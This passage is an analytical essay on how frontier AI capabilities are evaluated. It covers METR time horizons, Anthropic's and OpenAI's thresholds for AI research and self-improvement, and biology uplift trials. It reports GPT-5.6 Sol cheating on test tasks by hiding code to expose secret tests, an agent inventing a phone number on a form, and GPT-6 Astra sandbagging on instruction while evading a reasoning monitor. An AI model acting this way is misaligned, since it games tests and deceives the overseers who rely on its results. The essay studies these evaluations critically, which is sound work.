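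METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the new suite, even with its extra tasks, as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solved most of it. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The website Tokenfeed gives the model's estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only five of the 228 tasks were long enough to test it at that level.

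| Model | Suite | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Enlarged | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | Enlarged | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | Enlarged | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
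| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Enlarged | Over 270 h | Not given |

Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Suppose a model attempts five long tasks once each and solves four. Its observed success rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. A model with a true success rate at the lower limit would solve four or more of the five tasks only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would solve four or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

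The logistic curve converts that uncertainty into a wide range of time horizons. If each of the five tasks takes a person 20 hours and *β* is 0.86, a success rate of 80% corresponds to a horizon of 100 hours, the bottom of the interval to about seven hours, and the top to more than 9,000 hours.

METR's fit also uses the shorter tasks, which mainly help set the lower limit on a model's time horizon. A model with a seven-hour horizon would fail about half the tasks of that length, and METR would see those failures. The suite has no 200-hour tasks for a stronger model to fail, so it can't set an upper limit in the same way. Easy tasks add almost no information about the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take a person four minutes or less.

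METR learns more from a new task than from another run on an old one, because a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Running five tasks six times each is therefore less informative than running 30 different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result for 83% of the pairs of model and task. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent.

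METR could extend the curve beyond its longest task, but the curve may change shape there. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may level off again, or rise steeply, above 30 hours.

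### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how little can be learned from a time horizon once a model reaches the longest tasks in the suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

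METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave the lowest of the three estimates in the table. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate about 24 times as high. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress.

Counting a cheating run as a failure can hide an ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run avoids both errors, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why that interval reaches 11,400 hours. With more long tasks, METR would have had more honest runs, but a model that cheated on most of them would still have been hard to measure.

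METR published all three figures but considered none of them a robust measurement. To judge the risk, it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

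That conclusion may well be right. Fully automating research is much harder than achieving a long time horizon on tidy software tasks, and even the 270-hour figure would not have shown that the model could do it. But the evidence was weaker than a working test would have provided. A trend based on earlier models can't show that a new model has jumped ahead of it, and METR depended on the developer's own benchmark scores, as it later did with Mythos 5.1.

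METR has kept evaluating models since then. It lists its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the developer, as it does its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model was added to the time-horizon chart, which Nguyen and Fithian say ended with Claude Mythos in May.

### A few very long runs

Evaluators can test models on longer tasks by running far fewer of them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for giving a model one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world, and studying in detail what it does. People may step in when something unrelated to the test blocks the model, such as a check that the user is human.

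In their first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. Of the roughly $1,000 cost, $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but the agent was at fault only once, when it lost track of some login details. They also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

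Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a similar experiment in which a team of Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues point out that nobody can afford to repeat such experiments hundreds of times, so benchmarks with many tasks have to stay cheaper and simpler.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, is a compromise between the two. Models rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and automatic tests compare their version with the original. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. A single run on another task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The original study allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs.

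Epoch AI got tasks of this length without paying anyone to spend months on them. It estimates that the biology toolkit would take an engineer two to 17 weeks, but it did not time anyone doing the work. The top of that range is more than eight times the bottom, so the estimate can't support a precise time horizon. The programs are also public, and models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI thinks memorisation does not explain most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they apparently had memorised.

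Rebuilding a program also suits today's models unusually well, because they can keep checking their work against the original. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June notes that agents complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse on tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. A high MirrorCode score could therefore overstate how well a model would handle a long cyberattack. In its first industry-wide risk report, METR used MirrorCode alongside eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

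MirrorCode's public leaderboard also limits each attempt, to ten billion tokens and seven days. The time limit would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through. Epoch AI doesn't explain why it chose seven days. It runs 30 tasks three times each, and if all 90 attempts cost as much as the $2,600 run, testing one model would cost $234,000.

When evaluators run a task only once, they learn little about how reliably a model can do it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that luck can then affect the results more than the choice of model does, so evaluators can't use them to rank models. Other researchers may also be unable to reproduce a run, especially if it depended on a live website or on someone deciding to step in. Publishing the logs lets them check the analysis but doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

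A single success proves that a model can do the task, which makes these tests useful as early warnings. But at the usual 95% confidence level, one success is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% upwards, and one failure with any rate up to 97.5%. Even three failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to about 71%. To show that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, evaluators would need 36 straight failures.

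At $2,600 a run, 36 attempts would cost about $94,000. A large developer could easily pay that and run all the attempts at once. But if each took 19 days, none would finish within the ten business days that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

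## Pass marks for autonomous replication and AI research

The number of attempts affects how certain a test result is and, if the test has a pass mark, can also determine whether the model reaches it. Anthropic's first pass mark for autonomy is a useful example because its rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's policy set a mark for early signs of autonomous replication, in which a model obtains money and computers, copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down. The mark was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that would each take an expert about two to eight hours. A model that reached it would need the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's later report on Claude 3 Opus gave more detailed rules. The model attempted five tasks and passed a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

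### How ten attempts change the result

Neither the policy's definition nor the rules in the report give a reason for the 50%, the five tasks or the ten attempts. Two passes out of five is 40% and three is 60%, so a model had to pass at least three tasks to reach the mark. Anthropic may have chosen 50% because it is a round number, but that is an inference.

Anthropic said it planned to design the tasks as simpler steps towards full replication, with advice from ARC Evals (now METR). Eight hours is one working day, which makes it a convenient upper limit, though Anthropic did not give this as the reason.

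Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass is cautious, because a model that fails nine times without alerting anyone could still escape on the tenth. This is a good reason to allow more than one attempt, but it doesn't explain why the number should be ten instead of twenty.

Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at every task. Its chance of passing a task within *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

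which is about 40% for ten attempts. Its chance of passing at least three of the five tasks is then

10*P*³(1 − *P*)² + 5*P*⁴(1 − *P*) + *P*⁵ ≈ 32%.

| Attempts per task | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five | Success rate per attempt needed for an even chance of reaching the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 8% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 6.7% |
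| 20 | 64% | 75% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | Over 99.99% | 0.7% |

This model almost never reaches the mark with one attempt per task and almost always reaches it with a hundred. It would probably fail with ten attempts and probably pass with twenty. The last column shows that the 50% figure means little unless the number of attempts is also given. Under Anthropic's rules, a model had an even chance of reaching the mark if it succeeded on only 6.7% of its attempts.

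The calculation assumes that all the tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. Real results are more uneven. In METR's data, a model that fails a task once usually fails it again. If a model always completes two of the five tasks and never completes the other three, extra attempts make no difference.

Using only five tasks adds another source of error. A model that can pass 70% of all tasks of this kind would still pass fewer than three of five chosen at random about one time in six.

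### Was the 50% a threshold or a warning?

Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus called the mark a "yellow line". In a 2024 online discussion, a member of the company's alignment stress-testing team explained that this is a test score above which testers can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the "red line", the level at which it definitely has the dangerous capability. The yellow line is set lower than the red line to leave room for errors in the test and give the developer time to strengthen its safeguards.

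A critic in the discussion objected that the 2023 policy had set the threshold itself at 50%. If so, Anthropic had relabelled its red line as a yellow line without announcing a change, and a model could score above 50% without triggering ASL-3. The employee replied that only the terminology differed.

The policy's wording supported both readings. Its definition of ASL-3 referred to a 50% success rate on the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix called the tests "warning sign evaluations" and described its five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. Another participant concluded that the threshold was 50% on this general kind of task, not on those five, and that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic accepted this and apologised.

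The same participant pointed out a different problem with that reading. If the five tasks were typical of their kind, a model that scored 50% was already at the red line, so the yellow line gave no warning. If the tasks were unusually easy, the mark could serve as a warning, but the report should have stated that they were easy.

Allowing ten attempts per task could have supplied the missing safety margin. Suppose the red line is a 50% success rate on single attempts. With ten attempts, a model would probably trigger the alarm once that rate passed 6.7%. Anthropic did not give this as its reason for allowing ten attempts, so the margin may have been accidental.

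An early reader of the policy asked Anthropic to define the capability separately from the test. Otherwise, if Anthropic's testers failed to bring out the capability, someone could argue that the model was below ASL-3 by definition.

In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest round of testing, and that the policy was ambiguous about whether this required a formal amendment. It thought the new tasks were a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That may be true, but 50% can be much harder to reach on one set of tasks than on another, so the standard may have changed even though the pass mark did not.

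### From a score to a job description

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced the percentage with a description of two abilities. A model would reach the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute, which Anthropic put at roughly a thousandfold in a year. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two, calling the first ability AI R&D-4 and the second AI R&D-5.

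One critic argued that Anthropic had replaced a number that outsiders could check with a promise to show later that its models were below the threshold. The critic worried that the company could loosen the standard as its models improved. Others replied that the old threshold had never been precise, because its tasks were only placeholders.

The new wording describes the danger better. A company that can replace its junior researchers with copies of a model can speed up its own research, whereas passing three tasks out of five has no such direct consequence. But the new wording does not specify a test that anyone can run. Anthropic therefore kept an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help, and would treat any model that fell short of it as below the full threshold too. The checkpoint saved a lot of work while models were weak,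 because Anthropic did not have to work out how to test whether a model could replace a researcher until one could do those tasks.

By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this easier route was almost unavailable. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card. The model solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems, just over one short of the mark, which was again 50%. On a test of training a language model faster, it achieved a 34-fold speed-up, where the mark was fourfold. Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out AI R&D-4 and that it would probably stop using them.

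One result depended on the test's set-up, much as the 2023 mark depended on the number of attempts. The model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Anthropic set the mark at a 300-fold speed-up, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, which is under the mark.

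### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic based its verdict mainly on its staff survey, in which none of the 16 participants ended up believing that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Their first answers were less reassuring. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as estimating that the model helped them very little in their own work. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, became more pessimistic about what the model could do.

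The inconsistencies were a good reason to follow up, and Anthropic disclosed the original answers. But it describes no such follow-up with the eleven employees who gave reassuring answers. If any of them had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Checking only the alarming answers can lower the number of yes answers but can't raise it. thezvi also suspects the follow-up may have reminded the five how important it was not to say yes, and asks how many yes answers would have changed the decision. The passages he quotes don't give a number.

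The wording of the question is a bigger problem. According to thezvi, it asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, which is a serious possibility, they would all have answered no. He argues that Anthropic needed to rule the capability out, not just find it unlikely.

Anthropic's written standard was somewhat looser than that. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances in how people use and improve it after training. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under a lightly revised version of that policy. The survey question fits even the looser standard poorly, since few people would call a 45% chance unlikely. Anthropic could have asked each employee for a probability instead, which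 would have taken no longer.

In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It also wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed it, already difficult with Opus 4.5, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The verdict mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway. It had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write one for every clearly more capable model, so that it would not have to rely on the subjective assessments alone. If Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The sabotage report covers much of the same ground, although Anthropic has more freedom over the content of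 a voluntary report than a required one.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was harsher in a comment that thezvi quotes. He thought relying on a survey was totally against the spirit of the original policy, and that keeping to the 2023 commitments would probably have required temporarily halting development. thezvi thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was the right decision but that the process behind it was breaking down.

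### Twice the progress or twice the productivity

Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 described the AI research threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant the pace of improvement in capabilities, and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance.

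The choice of meaning could have changed a verdict. Employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. If the threshold refers to productivity, the median estimate had already reached it.

There are good reasons to prefer the reading Anthropic chose. Suppose a research project spends half its time on work by people and half waiting for experiments to run on computers. If the people work twice as fast, the project takes three-quarters as long, so progress speeds up by only a third. Even if their work took no time at all, progress would only double in speed. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable, as the range from 30% to 700% suggests. The clarification did remove the reading under which Anthropic's models looked closest to the threshold, but the timing does not prove that Anthropic reworded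 the threshold to avoid crossing it.

The clarified threshold is still hard to apply before a release. A company can observe that capabilities are improving twice as fast only after this has gone on for some months, and it needs to decide about a new model before then. Its staff therefore have to forecast how the model will affect the pace of research. METR had much more evidence than 16 survey answers when it assessed Mythos 5.1, but someone still had to turn that evidence into a forecast.

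### OpenAI's route to "below High"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as well as biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. All three categories have the same two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI has judged every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model discussed here to be below High in self-improvement, and it has based those judgments more on tests than on surveys.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduced five tests. A model has to find real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, speed up programs for OpenAI's own hardware, train a small language model faster, improve an existing model within five hours, and compete on 72 machine-learning problems. OpenAI dropped one older test because models were close to the maximum score and another because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Impossible problems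 make a model more likely to be judged safe. If a fifth of the problems have no solution, even a perfect model scores 80%, so no model could reach a pass mark set above that.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 78.05% on the debugging test (32 of the 41 bugs), higher than its predecessor. OpenAI places this score below its "indicative threshold" for High, but its discussion of the result doesn't give the threshold or the reason for it. One more bug would have raised the score to 80.5%, which would have put Astra over the threshold if it were 80%. An appendix about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, describes Astra as below the "Critical" threshold on the same test. This is probably a slip, but it leaves readers unsure which level the threshold belongs to. For its biology tests, the same card states each threshold and where it came from.

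OpenAI mentions no threshold when discussing the other four tests. It describes Astra as strong at speeding up programs for OpenAI's hardware. For the tests of improving an existing model and solving machine-learning problems, it shows Astra's results only in charts, without comment. It states a limitation only for the test of training a small language model. The best human solution to that test scores 72.38%, meaning it cuts training time by 72.38% and so trains the model about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI points out that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and run a training project at the scale of OpenAI's leading models.

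That caveat is correct, but it would also be correct if Astra had got a perfect score. A low score on this test counts as evidence that the model is below High, but OpenAI can set aside a high score because the task is too small. For a high score to count as evidence too, OpenAI would have to state in advance what score would make it worry.

The amount of testing also varied. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports new biology and hacking tests for them. It says OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the updated Sol had performed similarly to the July version on several general tests, and the July version had been below High. That reason is sensible for a minor update, as long as the general tests would reveal a jump in research ability. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported two of the five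 tests.

External evaluation was also uneven. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, but the self-improvement section of Astra's card includes no external evaluation. The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* had already criticized the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, in which self-improvement was the only category without an external evaluator.

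The essay mainly criticizes OpenAI's Critical level. One sign of reaching this level is that new generations of models arrive five times as fast for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years of normal progress before anyone had to act, compared with 14 months of progress at Anthropic's twofold rate. The essay also objects that OpenAI has not defined "generation" or specified how many months "several" means.

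It proposes replacing this with a fixed mark. Work would halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. Two working months are about 334 hours, eleven times as long as the longest task in METR's current suite. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the result can also depend heavily on how testers count cheating. A halt in the whole company's work could therefore depend on a scoring rule. The proposal needs longer tasks and an agreed way to treat cheating to be any clearer than the threshold it would replace.

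### Scores or judgment

Outsiders can check a fixed pass mark in a way that they can't check a judgment. If Anthropic had reported that a model passed three of the five tasks in 2024, any reader could have asked why it had not applied ASL-3. But the mark has this advantage only if the developer also fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the scaffold in advance, since changing any of these can change whether a model passes. Even then, the mark doesn't stay useful for long. Anthropic and OpenAI both abandoned tests within a few years because their models had become too capable for them.

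People judging a model can consider things that these test sets don't measure. Anthropic's employees reported that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for a researcher's work but struggled to manage week-long tasks, revise its plans and find simple solutions. These weaknesses could plausibly explain why a model that beats the kernel pass mark still can't replace a colleague.

People can also notice when results don't fit together, which thezvi considers the best defence against a model that deliberately does badly on tests. Other ways of ruling this out are becoming less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows only that Astra can do this when told to, but a score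 below a pass mark is reassuring only if the model was trying.

The people making these judgments mostly work for the company that wants to release the model. The 16 employees would have known which answer made the release simpler, though there is no direct evidence that the schedule influenced them, and a company set on hiding disagreement would not have published their first answers. Anthropic could reduce this problem with little effort by asking for probabilities, deciding beforehand what result would count as a yes, and following up on reassuring answers as well as alarming ones. Including people from outside the company would help more, though they would need enough time with the model to form a view.

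A developer can also combine the two methods by treating a score above the mark as final unless an outside reviewer agrees that the test was misleading. Staff could still use their judgment to raise the alarm about a model with low scores, but they couldn't dismiss a high score on their own. The drawback is false alarms, which would become more common as models outgrew the tests. For AI R&D-4, a false alarm would have been a small burden on Anthropic, since it wrote a similar report for Opus 4.6 voluntarily. If crossing a mark meant halting development, as the critic of OpenAI's threshold proposes, a false alarm would be far more disruptive, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to make the test hard to pass.

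## Biology question sets and laboratory trials

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied strong safeguards to models that may not need them, because the tests they can finish before a release no longer settle whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Testers can approach that question by giving the model written questions about laboratory problems, which it answers within hours, or by giving novices access to the model and seeing what they manage to do in a real laboratory, which takes months. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that the quick tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. The results of the laboratory trial it had supported were also ambiguous.

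### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice laboratory problems. Virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge that could matter to an attacker rather than the ability to carry out an attack, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out.

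A model that guesses true or false at random for each statement gets a four-statement question completely right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, and would probably have scored higher with a whole afternoon for each question. The short sessions saved expert time, but they also made it easier for a model to outscore the experts and look dangerous.

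Scores on this test can be based on different sets of questions. OpenAI used 350 questions for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 322 for Astra in September. The Beam report covers only the 107 of the benchmark's 279 questions that need no image. The human score used for comparison has also changed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) gave an average human score of 40% on a 350-question set, nearly twice the later figure. OpenAI may have switched to stricter scoring in between. Every model in the older comparison also beat the 40% average, so the change did not turn a pass into a fail.

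Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of questions to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical training, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

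| Who took the virology test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts without AI | 22.1% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by SecureBio | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by OpenAI | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by OpenAI | 55.8% |

Across all the tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. On most of the benchmarks, though, the models alone did better than the novices who used them.

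Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the main published paper for one long virology task, and AI made no clear difference on it. They suspect that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, part of AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks stood in for stages of building a virus and involved no dangerous pathogens. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody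 taught them the laboratory work.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

Anthropic said it had supported a trial, probably this one, but didn't name it. Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and they published six days before Anthropic's statement. Staff at several other AI companies also helped, so the link is an inference.

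The trial was too small for so difficult a job. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The formula for weighing a failed test applies here too. Taking 5% as the chance of a false positive, a result with no significant effect multiplies the odds that AI really doubles a novice's odds of success by

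(1 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

Someone who had thought a doubling was as likely as no effect would still give it a 40% chance after seeing that result alone. The result multiplies the odds of a tripling, relative to no effect, by about 0.28, so the trial is stronger evidence against large effects. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

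Other measures suggested that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

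Practical limits also shaped the trial. One task started late for logistical reasons. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. They did this before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer, and 81% of the participants were undergraduates, so the academic calendar may have set its length. Hong and colleagues suggest a longer trial might have let more people finish.

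### Why the answers did not carry over

The two studies tested many of the same models, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the gap in their results. UK AISI, the UK government's institute, also found a large effect on written tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan.

| Study | What novices did | Effect of AI | Interval |
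|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and did computer tasks | 4.16 times the odds of success | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AISI | Wrote a laboratory plan | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | Did the laboratory work | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

A written question leaves out most of what a novice finds difficult. The expert who wrote it has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and listed the possible explanations. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. The virology test measures only knowledge of troubleshooting. It doesn't show whether someone has the manual skill to carry out the advice, or could keep a project going for weeks after the first attempt failed.

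The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Those with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong details. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

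The laboratory trial also left things out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and their AI training lasted four hours. An attacker with a year to practise might benefit much more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

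UK AISI has seen better results for novices, which are more worrying for security. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its statement that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But some novices in the Active Site trial succeeded without AI, so the important figure is the difference between the success rates with and without it. UK AISI has said it hopes to publish more of this research.

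### How far behind a trial falls

Claude Opus 4, one of the main models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, was almost nine months old when they published on 18 February 2026. Anthropic had by then released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. Participants could use new models as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended and Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The result therefore mostly concerns models from the first half of 2025.

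The laboratory work took only about a quarter of the time between the first session and publication. Analysis, writing and any other steps took the remaining six months, which a team that had run such a trial before could probably shorten. Developers may also have learned the result before the public did, since their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

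The Active Site trial came out six months after the newest model its participants could use, which was fast by the standards of medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before the trial was published. For the median preprint, the gap was only three months.

Even a faster trial would not fit between the end of a model's training and its launch. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, a seventh of the time the novices spent in the laboratory. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that four people took more than a year to set it up and run it. They had to pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants.

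Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. The note's author thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such a trial well. A developer can reuse a question set on every new model at little extra cost, but the author points out that benchmarks often become too easy for new models within months.

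Some large studies with human participants can take place before a model's release, at least when the developer shares the model early enough. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that used a pre-release model and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable "red teams" of non-specialists, divided into three groups.

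### Caution without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters to block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards, but its policy allowed it to apply them early. It wanted practice with them before they became essential, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold for requiring them.

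OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Sol, the strongest of the three models, scored above the pass mark on the virology questions but got only 43.5% on the test of errors in published protocols, where the pass mark was 54%. Astra later scored below the pass mark on that test too. OpenAI still treated all three models as High "precautionarily", but noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

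In both cases, quick tests that probably overstate how much a model helps in practice led to more protection. This suggests that convenient testing does not always make models look safer. The direction of the error depends on whether the shortcut makes the test harder or easier than the real task. A token limit hides successes that a longer run would reveal, while a written question can make a model look more useful to a novice than it is.

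The caution also depended on the companies' rules and on cost. Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, so unclear results led it to add stronger safeguards in 2025. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same scores would have allowed a release under the weaker ones. Anthropic also found ASL-3 affordable, but it has since said that the safeguards it once planned for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. When it rewrote its policy with looser commitments in 2026, it gave unclear evidence, which it called the "zone of ambiguity", as one of three reasons.

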